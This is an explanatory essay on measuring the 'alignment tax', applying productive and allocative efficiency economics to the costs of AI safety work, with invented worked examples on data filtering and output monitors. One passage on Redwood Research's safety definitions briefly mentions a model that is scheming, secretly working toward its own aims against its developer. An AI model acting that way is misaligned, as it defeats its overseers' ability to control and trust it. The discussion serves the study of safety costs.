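# The Alignment Tax as a Productive or an Allocative Loss: Measuring What Safety Costs in Frontier Model Training

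## What the alignment tax is and where it arises in building a model

The alignment tax, sometimes called the safety tax, is the extra cost, lost performance or delay that comes from making an AI system safe, compared with building it without that aim. It includes spending on extra testers, but much of it is not a direct expense, such as when a model translates French a little worse after safety training. Strictly, alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. In practice, people apply the term "alignment tax" to all kinds of safety work, including measures against misuse by a model's own users, and this wider sense is more useful for measuring what safety costs.

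### Where a developer spends

The main input for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, is compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on proposals for pacing AI, reports that the compute used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A chip running a safety test cannot also serve customers or train the next model, so safety work has an opportunity cost even on hardware the developer already owns.

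Developers start spending on compute long before they train the model they will release. They run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. Final runs also took a minority of the spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Safety research, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), draws on the same research and development budget.

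Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, it takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. One safety measure at this stage is to remove documents that contain dangerous knowledge from the training data before pretraining begins. Pretraining produces a base model, which does little except continue text. It may follow a question with more questions. It also reproduces the falsehoods and abuse in its training data, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, attributes to text prediction being the only training objective.

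Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developer uses those predictions as the reward to train the assistant further. RLHF serves as a safety measure because raters can mark down harmful answers, but they also mark down unhelpful ones. The same run can therefore make the product both safer and more useful, which makes its cost hard to divide between the two.

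Developers then test the model, alternating between post-training and evaluation until the results meet their specifications. The safety measure at this stage is a test for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a weapon. Such tests take staff and compute and can delay a release.

Inference is the use of the finished model. Every question uses computing power, so the cost recurs for as long as the model is in service. It is higher for reasoning systems because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. A common safety measure at this stage is a filter that detects and blocks harmful requests or outputs. Developers rarely rely on one safeguard. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how they combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when one fails. A model built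 that way has safety costs at several stages.

### How the term arose

The idea of an alignment tax is older than the phrase. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argued that aligning an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, would take extra code and testing and would rule out some of the fastest ways of working. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one that cuts every corner and one that hurries but stays careful enough to have a better than 25 percent chance of success. He proposed that the careful project would take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever was less. He supported this largely by analogy, for instance to NASA's nearly bug-free software at a hundred times the cost per line, so the figure is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement.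 The comparison also doesn't hold the product fixed, because the careful project produces an aligned advanced AI and the other produces an unaligned superintelligence without limits.

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the first use of the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described a tension between an AI that is robustly trying to do what he wants and one that is competent, and he defined the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". When Christiano (2019) posted the talk's main slide in *AI alignment landscape*, the researcher Rohin Shah defined the term in a comment as "extra technical cost for safety".

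Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax, and the *alignment tax* entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki still builds on his distinction. One is to pay it, by persuading individual developers to bear the cost or helping groups of them coordinate to bear it together. The other is to reduce it, by advancing kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. Reducing the tax requires a better technique, which may not exist.

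In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used tests to measure the alignment tax, which they defined as performance lost through alignment. They tested models after simple interventions, such as a prompt describing how a good assistant behaves. Small models lost performance, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, got better at coding, which the group counted as an alignment bonus. The tax can therefore be negative. However, test scores don't measure the extra months that Yudkowsky had in mind.

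### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* brought together the different meanings of "alignment tax". Most of its examples come from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, which Leike helped lead. InstructGPT is a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions.

Leike defined a *performance tax* as a fall in a model's performance on a given capability compared with an unaligned baseline. He suggested expressing the loss as the extra inference compute needed to make up for it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had already reported such a loss in InstructGPT. RLHF made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of question answering and French-to-English translation, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing updates on ordinary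 pretraining text into the fine-tuning. Leike counted DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, as another case because its safeguards made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and spread more widely, though he acknowledged that this was only a correlation.

The *development tax* is effort and expense, such as researchers' time, compute and pay for human raters. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT cost about 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. The share of compute was smaller. Ouyang and colleagues reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning of their largest model and 60 for the version with reinforcement learning, which together come to less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second.) Salaries, raters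 and trial runs could well account for the difference, but Leike gave no breakdown. He also thought that most of the cost would have been the same for a model ten times smaller or larger. If so, the percentage is a poor guide to the tax on the far bigger models that came later.

Leike's remaining category, the *time-to-deployment tax*, is the wall-clock time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release. The work runs in sequence, from collecting prompts and demonstrations to human evaluation, and each step usually needs debugging. For GPT-3 the whole pipeline took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI had code and data to reuse and could produce "a pretty good model" within three months. He did not expect this saving to last, because people would struggle to judge the work of more capable models, and aligning those models would require new methods.

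These numbers come from the GPT-3 generation and are now of historical interest. The threefold division was not entirely new even then, since *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had already separated performance, cost and date as ways a safe system might lose out to an unsafe one. Both schemes follow the places where a manager would notice trouble: test scores, the budget and the schedule.

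### The same capabilities or different ones

Sorting alignment costs by where they appear does not show what happened to the product. InstructGPT's losses in translation are a performance tax if the developer leaves them alone. Mixing pretraining text back in recovers most of the loss but requires some additional training, which moves the cost to the development budget. Raters liked the answers equally well either way, but the remedy gives users a model with nearly its old abilities for a little more money, instead of one that is weaker at translation.

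Development spending is ambiguous in the same way. A developer may pay human raters to help prevent harmful answers or to help make a model follow instructions, and an accountant would enter both under the same heading. But a model that follows instructions is a different product from a base model, and one that customers wanted. Leike noted that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size.

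Suppose a developer adds a monitor, a second model that checks every answer before the user sees it. If the monitor never blocks anything a legitimate user wanted, the product is still as good at code, mathematics and virology, but each answer takes more compute. OpenAI runs something close to this. Its announcement of models for classifying unsafe content, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, put the share of total compute devoted to safety reasoning as high as 16 percent in some launches. At that level, checking adds about 19 percent to the other compute (16 units for every 84). Leike's three definitions don't obviously cover this addition, since no score falls, development is over and the release date has passed. Kokotajlo did cover it, because he counted the cost of operating a system as well as the cost of building it.

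Suppose instead that the developer skips the monitor and removes virology from the training data. Apart from the labour of sorting documents, the training run costs about the same, and answers take no longer to compute. But the model has much less knowledge of virology, which makes it less useful both to someone planning a biological weapon and to someone working on a vaccine. This changes the model's capability mix, meaning which abilities it has and how strong each one is.

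An economist would call the cost of the monitor a productive loss, because the same capabilities now cost more to produce. The filter raises an allocative question, because the developer has produced different capabilities. Whether that is a loss depends on how much the missing virology capability was worth, and to whom. Most real safety measures are less clear-cut than these two. How much of the alignment tax comes from producing the same capabilities safely, how much comes from producing different ones, and what evidence could distinguish the two?

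## Productive and allocative efficiency, and how to split a loss between them

Economists separate the two kinds of loss with a curve called the production frontier. For a developer with a fixed budget whose models have only two abilities worth measuring, coding and biology, the frontier consists of the achievable combinations where the developer could not have made the model better at one without making it worse at the other. Combinations beyond the frontier are out of reach on that budget. Most of the combinations within reach fall short of the frontier, so the developer could have made the model better at coding without making it worse at biology. More generally, Zelenyuk (2021) states in *Performance Analysis* that a producer on the frontier can make more of one output only by making less of another or by using more of some input.

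A developer below the production frontier is productively inefficient, because it could deliver the same abilities for less money or better ones for the same money. Two models on the frontier may cost the same even if one is strong at coding and weak at biology and the other is the reverse. Which of them is better depends on what people want, not on how they are produced. Allocative efficiency means producing the mix of abilities that is worth the most after subtracting its cost, and a company can fall well short of it while being productively efficient.

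The frontier moves over time. Coelli (1995), in *Recent Developments in Frontier Modelling and Efficiency Measurement*, separates two ways for farming to become more productive. Someone can invent a better plough, which pushes the frontier outward, or farmers can learn to use the existing ploughs properly, which brings them closer to it. The minimum alignment tax therefore depends on when it is measured, and a safety technique that was the cheapest available in 2022 may be wasteful today.

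On the cost side, the counterpart of the frontier is the cost function. For a list of abilities y, it gives the smallest bill for which anyone could produce them:

C(y) = the minimum of w·x over all input lists x that can produce y

Here x lists the inputs, such as chip-hours, electricity and engineers' time, w lists their prices, and w·x is the total bill. Using the total bill avoids the mistake of judging efficiency by a single input. Coelli gives the example of tonnes of wheat per hectare, which is a poor measure of a farm's efficiency because it ignores labour, fuel and fertiliser, and a farmer who tries to maximise it will use too much of all three. An alignment tax counted only in chip-hours has the same fault, since a developer can lower it by hiring more human raters.

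### Two meanings of "allocative"

The word "allocative" has two established meanings, and the same safety cost can count as allocative under one and not under the other.

In welfare economics, allocative efficiency concerns outputs, specifically whether resources go into the right quantities of the right goods. Leibenstein (1966) uses the term this way in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, where he treats monopolies and tariffs as causes of allocative loss. Both leave people with too little of some goods and too much of others.

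In the literature on measuring firms' performance, "allocative" often concerns inputs. This meaning goes back to Michael Farrell, a Cambridge economist who worked out in 1957 how to score the efficiency of a business. *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement* (Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell, 2004) sums up his two components as avoiding the waste of resources and avoiding their misallocation "in light of their relative prices". Farrell called the second component "price efficiency", according to Coelli. Later economists came to prefer "allocative efficiency".

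Farrell's method is easiest to follow for a firm that makes one product from two inputs, with constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles the output). On a diagram with one input on each axis, point P shows how much of each input the firm uses per unit of output. The isoquant is a curve through the smallest input combinations that still yield one unit. A straight line from the origin O to P crosses the isoquant at Q, where the firm would use less of each input but in the same proportions as at P. Farrell's technical efficiency is the ratio OQ/OP. Economists call this a radial measure because moving from P to Q shrinks both inputs by the same factor, along a ray from the origin.

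Prices come in next. All input combinations with the same total cost lie on a straight line, and the lowest such line that still touches the isoquant shows the minimum cost of one unit. Let R be the point where that line crosses the ray from O to P. Farrell's allocative efficiency is OR/OQ, and the product of the two ratios is cost efficiency:

OR/OP = (OQ/OP) × (OR/OQ)

cost efficiency = technical efficiency × allocative efficiency

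Suppose a laboratory does a job with 5 units of chips at $1 million each and 5 units of engineers' time at $4 million each, so it spends $25 million. A better-run laboratory could do the job with 4 units of each, for $20 million, so the first laboratory's technical efficiency is 20/25, or 0.8. A laboratory that automated more of the work could do the same job with 8 units of chips and 2 of engineers' time, for $16 million, and no other combination is cheaper. Allocative efficiency in Farrell's sense is therefore 16/20, also 0.8, and cost efficiency is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

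Throughout this example, the product stays the same and only the way of making it changes. From here on, "allocative" is used in its welfare sense, which concerns the mix of capabilities produced. The $4 million that the laboratory loses by relying too heavily on engineers and the $5 million that it loses by using too much of everything are therefore both productive losses. Safety work offers many chances to make the first kind of mistake. A developer that pays people to read every flagged conversation, when an automatic classifier would do as well, has chosen a poor mix of inputs. In Farrell's vocabulary that is an allocative failure, even though the model's capabilities are unchanged. Zelenyuk distinguishes the two meanings as input-oriented and output-oriented allocative efficiency.

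Nobody can observe the isoquant directly, so Farrell estimated it by fitting a boundary of straight segments around the best performers in his data, which covered agriculture in 48 American states. Førsund and Sarafoglou (2003), in *The Tale of Two Research Communities*, describe this as the most pessimistic choice of frontier because the boundary lies as close to the observed producers as it can. The scores don't capture waste common to every producer. This is a serious limitation for AI, where only a few companies build the most capable models and a wasteful habit they all shared would look necessary.

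### Splitting the loss

Farrell's ratios compare ways of making one product. A safety measure may also change the product, so the calculation must include the value of each capability mix as well as its cost.

Let y₀ be the capability mix that the developer would have built without the safety measure, and y₁ the mix it built with the measure. V(y) is the value of a mix y, C(y) is its minimum cost, and E is what the developer spent on y₁. V, C and E must all cover the same period and activities, including running the model for its users. We assume for now that the developer would have built y₀ at minimum cost. We also leave safety itself off the list of capabilities, and this choice affects the result.

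Without the safety measure, the developer's model would have been worth V(y₀) − C(y₀) after costs. With it, the model is worth V(y₁) − E after costs. The loss is the difference:

Total loss = [V(y₀) − C(y₀)] − [V(y₁) − E]

To divide this, imagine a model that nobody built, one with the mix y₁ produced at its minimum cost. It would have been worth V(y₁) − C(y₁) after costs. Adding and subtracting C(y₁) inserts this model between the other two:

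Total loss = [E − C(y₁)] + {[V(y₀) − C(y₀)] − [V(y₁) − C(y₁)]}

The term in square brackets, E − C(y₁), is the productive loss, the amount the developer spent above the minimum cost of the abilities it delivered. The term in curly brackets is the allocative loss. It compares the two mixes as if the developer had produced each at minimum cost, so it excludes any overspending.

In an invented case, a developer would have spent $100 million on a mix worth $180 million without the safety measure. With the measure, it spent $97 million on a mix worth $170 million, which the best known methods could have produced for $92 million.

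- Total loss: (180 − 100) − (170 − 97) = 80 − 73 = 7
- Productive loss: 97 − 92 = 5
- Allocative loss: (180 − 100) − (170 − 92) = 80 − 78 = 2

Neither part of the loss appears in the developer's books. An accountant who compared the $97 million the company spent with the $100 million it would have spent otherwise might report that safety had saved $3 million. The change of mix on its own costs only $2 million, because the weaker mix is worth $10 million less but also costs $8 million less to produce. Someone who looked only at the product might attribute the whole $10 million to the change of mix.

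Farrell's cost efficiency is minimum cost divided by actual cost, here 92/97, or about 0.95, and the productive loss equals E × (1 − cost efficiency). A developer with enough data could divide this loss of 5 into the part due to using too much of every input and the part due to using inputs in the wrong proportions.

The productive loss does not depend on V, so two people who disagree completely about the worth of a virology tutor can still agree that the developer spent $5 million too much on the model it delivered. Calculating the loss requires the prices of chips and labour and an estimate of C(y₁), which is hard to make because C(y₁) is the cost of a model that nobody built.

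The allocative loss, by contrast, depends on how the mixes are valued. If the weaker mix is worth 174 rather than 170, the allocative loss is 80 − 82 = −2, a gain, and the total loss falls to 3. If the weaker mix is worth 150, the allocative loss is 22. The productive loss is 5 in every case because spending and minimum cost do not change. Benchmark data cannot replace the missing values, because scores measure how much of an ability was lost, not what anyone would have paid to keep it. Economists who study ordinary firms face a milder form of this problem. Zelenyuk writes that when prices are missing or unreliable, researchers often fall back on technical efficiency, which requires no prices. Doing the same for AI models would leave the allocative loss unmeasured.

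### The baseline, and why small changes of mix are cheap

The assumption that the developer would have built y₀ at minimum cost is generous. Leibenstein collected evidence that firms routinely spend more than they need to. In one of his cases, labour productivity at an Egyptian petroleum refinery was for years nearly double that at another less than half a mile away. New managers at the weaker refinery then began to make large improvements with the same workforce. He also cited reports from International Labour Organization advisers to factories, who found that simple changes to plant layout, materials handling and working methods often cut costs by more than 25 percent without new capital. Leibenstein called what these firms lacked X-efficiency, because motivation accounted for much of it but not all.

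If an AI developer is wasteful with or without safety work, E − C(y₁) charges ordinary waste to safety. The remedy is to subtract the waste that would have happened anyway. Write E₀ for what the developer would actually have spent on y₀. The productive loss due to the safety measure is then

[E − C(y₁)] − [E₀ − C(y₀)]

and the allocative loss stays as it was. In the example, a developer that would have spent 103 on the baseline model, 3 more than necessary, has a productive loss from safety of 5 − 3 = 2. The result can even be negative, if the safety work happens to impose some discipline on a sloppy project.

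Now suppose that the developer chose y₀ because no other mix offered more value after costs. By that measure of value, the allocative loss can't be negative, and it will be close to zero for small changes in the mix, because value after costs changes little near its maximum. Spending above the minimum is different, because each extra dollar reduces value by a full dollar, even when the excess is small.

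Leibenstein's figures for whole economies show the same pattern. The standard estimate of the loss from a monopoly is the area of a triangle, half the price distortion times the resulting fall in quantity. Halving the price distortion also halves the fall in quantity, so the loss shrinks to a quarter. Leibenstein deliberately chose extreme assumptions, with half of national output in monopolised industries, prices there 20 percent too high, and customers who cut their purchases by 1.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in price. The loss came to 1.5 percent of national income. The estimates in his table, for monopolies and tariffs in several countries, run from under 0.01 percent to 1 percent. A study of Chile put the possible gain from reallocating labour and capital at 9 to 15 percent, but it used rough impressions instead of data.

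These arguments don't establish that the alignment tax is mostly a productive loss. Leibenstein's comparison is too loose to support that conclusion even for factories, because it sets a share of national product against a share of costs in particular firms, and he acknowledged that those firms might not be typical. The hilltop argument is sounder, but it covers only small adjustments, and removing an ability entirely is a large one. It also holds only if y₀ was at the top of the hill to begin with, and anyone who values capabilities differently from the developer, as society at large may, has no reason to think it was.

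### Three cases

The formula is most useful where intuition goes wrong. The table applies it to three kinds of safety measure: one that weakens every ability equally, one that removes a single ability, and one that both raises costs and changes the mix. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars. In every row, the baseline mix is worth 180 and costs 100.

| Situation | V(y₁) | C(y₁) | E | Productive loss | Allocative loss | Total loss |
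|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training weakens every ability equally | 172 | 93 | 100 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Developer builds the same weaker model on purpose, with less compute | 172 | 93 | 93 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Developer filters virology out of the training data | 174 | 98 | 98 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Monitor checks every answer and wrongly blocks some virology | 176 | 99 | 112 | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Same monitor, with a second check on blocked answers | 180 | 100 | 114 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

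**An equal decline in every ability.** Suppose that safety training makes a model slightly worse at everything, by the same proportion, on an unchanged budget. The loss appears purely productive, since no ability has gained on any other. Farrell's method, applied to outputs instead of inputs, supports this classification. The method measures the common factor by which a producer could raise all its outputs with the inputs it already has, and here that factor accounts for the whole shortfall.

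The dollar formula attributes 7 of the 8 to production, because the developer spent 100 on a model that the best methods could have built for 93. The remaining 1 is how much more the stronger model would have been worth, after costs, than the weaker one. The formula attributes this to the mix because a capability mix is a list of levels, so a uniformly weaker model has a different mix even though its proportions are the same. Some profit-based measures count this part separately. *A Unifying Framework for Farrell Profit Efficiency Measurement* adds a third component to Farrell's two. Zelenyuk describes it as the gap between earning the most revenue from given inputs and earning the most profit, so it reflects the choice of how much to produce.

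The table's next row has the same model and the same test scores, but this developer decided that a weaker model would be safer and trained one with less compute. It wasted nothing, so its productive loss is zero. A uniform fall in benchmark scores is therefore compatible with a loss that is almost all productive and with one that is entirely allocative, and telling them apart requires knowing how much the developer spent on training.

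Other conventions would divide the 8 differently, and economists have not settled on one. In a numerical example, Aparicio (2013) found that the technical and allocative scores differed significantly depending on the approach. *Decomposition of Profit Efficiency* compares several ways of measuring the distance to the frontier, only one of which keeps both components between 0 and 1 and keeps prices out of the technical one. *The Directional Profit Efficiency Measure* takes each firm's shortfall in the direction of the most profitable point, so profit inefficiency is either entirely technical or entirely allocative. The dollar formula has parts that add up to a sum of money and a productive part that does not depend on what the capabilities are worth, but it counts a change of scale as a change of mix.

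Filtering virology out of the training data comes closest to a purely allocative loss. Users lose virology worth 6 and the developer saves 2, so the allocative loss is 4. The developer's bill of 98 includes the labour of sorting documents, which is part of the minimum cost as long as nobody knows a cheaper way to build a model with exactly these abilities. If the developer had instead trained on everything and then removed the virology, for a total of 103, the extra 5 would be a productive loss, because filtering would have produced the same mix of abilities for less.

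This case depends on being able to remove one ability without affecting the rest. Economic models usually make a similar assumption, called free disposal, that whoever can produce a bundle of goods can also produce a smaller one with the same inputs. Zelenyuk points out that this assumption fails for by-products such as carbon dioxide, which a factory may be able to cut only by cutting its useful output as well. Economists call this weak disposability. Knowledge in a model may also be weakly disposable. The documents that explain how viruses enter cells also teach cell biology, so a filter that removes them will weaken both abilities. In that case, V(y₁) is lower than a test of virology alone would suggest.

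Removing virology may also be possible but expensive. Suppose 103 were the least anyone could spend to produce a model without virology and with everything else intact. The productive loss would then be zero and the allocative loss would be 80 − (174 − 103) = 9. The extra spending would count as an allocative loss because the mix without virology is more expensive to make, and the developer made it as cheaply as anyone could.

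A monitor can cause both productive and allocative losses. The earlier example was idealised because the monitor blocked nothing a legitimate user wanted, but a real monitor makes mistakes. The one in the table adds a good deal to the running cost and also refuses some harmless questions about viruses, so users get a slightly weaker product. Its productive loss is 13 and its allocative loss is 3.

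The developer has some control over how the loss is divided. It can send every blocked answer to a slower and more careful check, which costs another $2 million and restores all the harmless answers, so users have the full baseline mix again. The productive loss rises from $13 million to $14 million, the allocative loss disappears, and the total falls from $16 million to $14 million. OpenAI made a similar exchange with InstructGPT when it paid for extra training on ordinary text to recover most of the lost performance. Whether such an exchange is worthwhile depends on the value of the restored abilities, which the productive loss leaves out. A manager told to minimise productive loss alone would reject the second check and leave the company $2 million worse off.

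## Whether safety is a cost or one of the products

The formula for splitting the loss did not include safety among the capabilities. In the worked example, the developer spent $97 million on capabilities that could have been produced for $92 million, and the whole $5 million difference counted as a productive loss. But the cheapest way to produce those capabilities may be to skip every test for dangerous abilities and release whatever comes out of training. If producing them at the safety level the developer chose costs at least $95 million, then $3 million of the loss was the minimum cost of that safety, and only the remaining $2 million was wasted.

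The $3 million is the *required overhead* and the $2 million is *waste*. Write C(y, s) for the least anyone could spend to produce the mix y at safety level s or better, and s₁ for the level the developer chose:

Productive loss = [C(y₁, s₁) − C(y₁)] + [E − C(y₁, s₁)]

5 = (95 − 92) + (97 − 95)

Better management can remove the waste but not the overhead, which shrinks only if the developer accepts less safety or someone invents a more efficient technique.

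### The argument for putting safety on the list

Whether the overhead deserves to be called a loss of efficiency at all depends on an argument with three premises:

1. Spending is a productive loss only if someone could have delivered the same products for less.
2. Safety is one of the products. People want it, it takes resources to make, and a developer can deliver more or less of it.
3. The developer reached its safety level as cheaply as anyone could.

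If all three premises are true, nobody could have delivered the same products for less. The developer is on the production frontier, and its safety spending is a choice of product mix, like deciding to build a model that is stronger at coding than at biology. Someone who rejects the second premise will judge the same developer inefficient. In the worked example, the third premise is false because the developer overspent by $2 million, which is a productive loss whether or not safety counts as a product.

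Listing safety as a product moves its overhead from the productive loss to the allocative loss. The total loss stays the same until someone also puts a value on the extra safety. The table shows these two steps separately, in millions of dollars.

| Treatment of safety | Productive loss | Allocative loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left off the list of products | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| On the list, but worth nothing | 2 | 5 | 7 |
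| On the list, and worth 9 more than the baseline's safety | 2 | −4 | −2 |

A developer could take only the first step, which would raise its cost efficiency from 92/97 (about 0.95) to 95/97 (about 0.98) even though it had done nothing differently.

### Product, standard or by-product

The first premise is only a definition, but the second requires a measure of safety good enough to show whether a cheaper method provides the same amount of safety. Such a measure exists for everyday harms, where a developer can give a model a fixed set of dangerous requests and count how often it complies.

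Safety from catastrophes is harder to measure. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, offers several definitions of safety for different purposes. One is the probability that the developer's AI does not cause a catastrophe by acting against the developer's intentions. Another is how well things can be expected to go if the model is scheming, meaning that it secretly works towards its own aims. No test measures either quantity directly, so people have to estimate them by argument. Two experts may agree on the $5 million but disagree about whether a monitor halves the risk or barely changes it. They will then also disagree about C(y₁, s₁), and therefore about how much of the $5 million was waste.

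Even when safety can be measured, it may be a minimum standard rather than a product. A theatre's required fire exits, for example, are part of the minimum cost of a lawful theatre, so they don't count as inefficiency, but a builder gets no credit for adding more than the law requires. Suppose the law demanded a safety level that the developer in the example could have reached for $94 million. The productive loss would be $3 million if safety is treated as a minimum standard, but $2 million if it is treated as a product, because the developer's extra $1 million bought safety above the legal level.

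Safety can also mean less of a harmful by-product, and economists have a way to measure efficiency in that case. Färe, Pasurka and colleagues (1989), in *Multilateral Productivity Comparisons When Some Outputs Are Undesirable*, studied mills that produce paper and pollutants together. They modified Farrell's method by dropping the assumption of free disposal for pollution and by treating good and bad outputs differently.

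*Productivity and Undesirable Outputs* (Chung and Färe, 1995) sets out the two assumptions behind this approach. One is weak disposability, here meaning that a mill can always cut its paper and its pollution by the same proportion. The other is null-jointness, meaning that a mill can avoid all pollution only by making no paper. Both have rough counterparts in AI. A developer can reduce help and harm together by serving fewer people, and a model that could never help anyone do harm would probably be useless.

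Chung and Färe score a producer by the largest β at which it could have made (1 + β) times its good output and (1 − β) times its bad output from the same inputs. A producer with a β of zero is on the frontier. Suppose an industry has only three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each with the same budget.

| Developer | Coding score | Harmful answers per million | Shortfall on coding alone | β with harm included |
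|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 63 | 24 | 0% | 0 |
| Birch | 60 | 8 | 5% | 0 |
| Cedar | 50 | 10 | 21% | 0.2 |

On coding alone, Birch looks slightly inefficient. When harmful answers are also counted, Birch is on the efficient frontier with Ash, and the two have different mixes of coding performance and safety. Cedar is inefficient on both measures. For the same money, it could have matched Birch, with a 20 percent higher coding score and 20 percent fewer harmful answers.

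Chung and Färe applied their method to data from 39 Swedish pulp and paper mills for 1986 to 1990, with pulp as the good output and three measures of water pollution as the bad ones. Productivity rose every year, by between 3 and 9 percent. An older index that gives no credit for cutting pollution produced no meaningful result for about a third of the observations. For the rest, it did not differ significantly from their index, so counting pollution does not always change the result.

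The mills recorded their pollution in tonnes. A developer can similarly count harmful answers because they are frequent, but has no such record for a catastrophe that may happen once or never. The by-product method therefore works best for the most common harms and helps least with the catastrophes that motivate much safety work.

### How to avoid defining waste away

Waste in a safety programme is a case of what Leibenstein called X-inefficiency. He listed four reasons the same inputs can yield different outputs: labour contracts leave much of the work unspecified, some inputs aren't sold on a market, nobody fully knows the production function, and competing firms imitate one another when uncertain.

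All four plausibly apply to safety work, especially the last two. No developer knows how much another hundred hours of adversarial testing will improve safety. Copying a rival's safety procedures is a natural response to that uncertainty, but it can spread a wasteful procedure through the whole industry.

Evidence from other industries suggests that such waste is common. *Harvey Leibenstein, and an anomaly called X-Efficiency* (Frantz, 2018) surveyed a selection of the roughly 300 empirical studies and put average efficiency at about 0.8, so firms typically operate about 20 percent short of their frontier. Frantz advocates the theory, and most of the studies he describes are of banks. The scores also depend on which outputs a study counts. A bank that checks its borrowers carefully will look inefficient in a study that counts loans but not how many go bad, as Birch did when only coding counted.

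The dispute over Leibenstein's theory centred on this dependence on the list of outputs. The Chicago economist George Stigler attacked the theory in 1976, and one of his main points, according to Leibenstein (1978) in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, was that X-efficiency is an illusion. Mefford (2017), in *X-efficiency*, gives the standard neoclassical reply that people who don't maximise output may be maximising something else, such as leisure. Leibenstein comes close to conceding the point in his original paper, where he describes workers and managers under light competitive pressure as choosing an easier life and better relations with colleagues over extra effort. If an easier life counts as one of the firm's products, this slack is not inefficient.

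If any benefit of safety work can count as a product, any spending on it can be called efficient. A developer might run the same test three times because the repetition makes staff feel calmer. If calm counts as a product, the second and third runs are efficient. One way to prevent this is to count something as a product only if someone outside the team that spends the money wants it and could check whether they had received it. Fewer harmful answers would qualify, but staff calm would not. A lower risk of catastrophe easily meets the first condition but only partly meets the second, so claims of efficient spending on it deserve more suspicion.

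### How the cost of safety grows with capability

If safety is a product, its price may depend on how capable the model is. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of developers racing to create a powerful AI system. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety, which it produces as follows:

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

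X_p is the compute used for performance and X_s is the compute used for safety. They produce a performance level p and a safety level s, which is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. An s of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 percent chance of no disaster. A and B describe how productive compute is in each use, and α and β (a different β from Chung and Färe's) describe how output responds to more compute.

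The trade-off parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A 1 percent improvement in performance p lowers safety s by about θ percent unless the developer uses more safety compute. To hold s constant, the developer must increase safety compute in proportion to p^(θ/α).

In one of the paper's illustrations, α = β = 0.5, so doubling performance requires four times as much performance compute. If θ is 1, the developer also needs four times as much safety compute to stay equally safe, and safety's share of the budget stays constant. If θ is 0.5, the developer needs only twice as much safety compute, and the share falls. If θ is 2, the developer needs sixteen times as much, and with continued scaling the share grows toward the whole budget.

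The dividing line is θ = α/β. When identical developers face a higher price for compute, the same threshold determines whether a disaster becomes less likely (θ above it) or more likely (θ below it). Jensen and colleagues checked this by solving the model for many sets of parameters but did not prove it in general. They also assume the power law for safety, and acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

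They interpret a high θ as a large safety tax and a low or negative θ as a small tax or none. In the terms used here, this conflates the size of the overhead with its growth. Even when θ is zero, a developer that spends no compute on safety gets an s of zero, so any safety requires some overhead. That overhead also depends on A. If α is 0.5, a technique that doubled A would cut the safety compute needed for a given s by three quarters.

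A negative θ would mean that better performance makes safety easier to achieve. Jensen and colleagues suggest this may hold where only safe systems sell, and give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. But customer demand makes safety more valuable without making it easier to produce, so it belongs in V rather than in the production function.

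The model cannot represent waste, because every unit of compute in it is fully effective. It also cannot represent joint costs, such as an RLHF run, because each unit goes to either performance or safety.

### Better techniques and bigger budgets

Redwood Research distinguishes two ways to make a developer's AI safer. One is to improve safety technology, so that a given sacrifice of usefulness yields more safety, which pushes out the frontier between the two. The other is to increase the safety budget, the amount of usefulness the developer is willing to give up, which moves the developer along its existing frontier. A large enough budget might mean not deploying a model at all.

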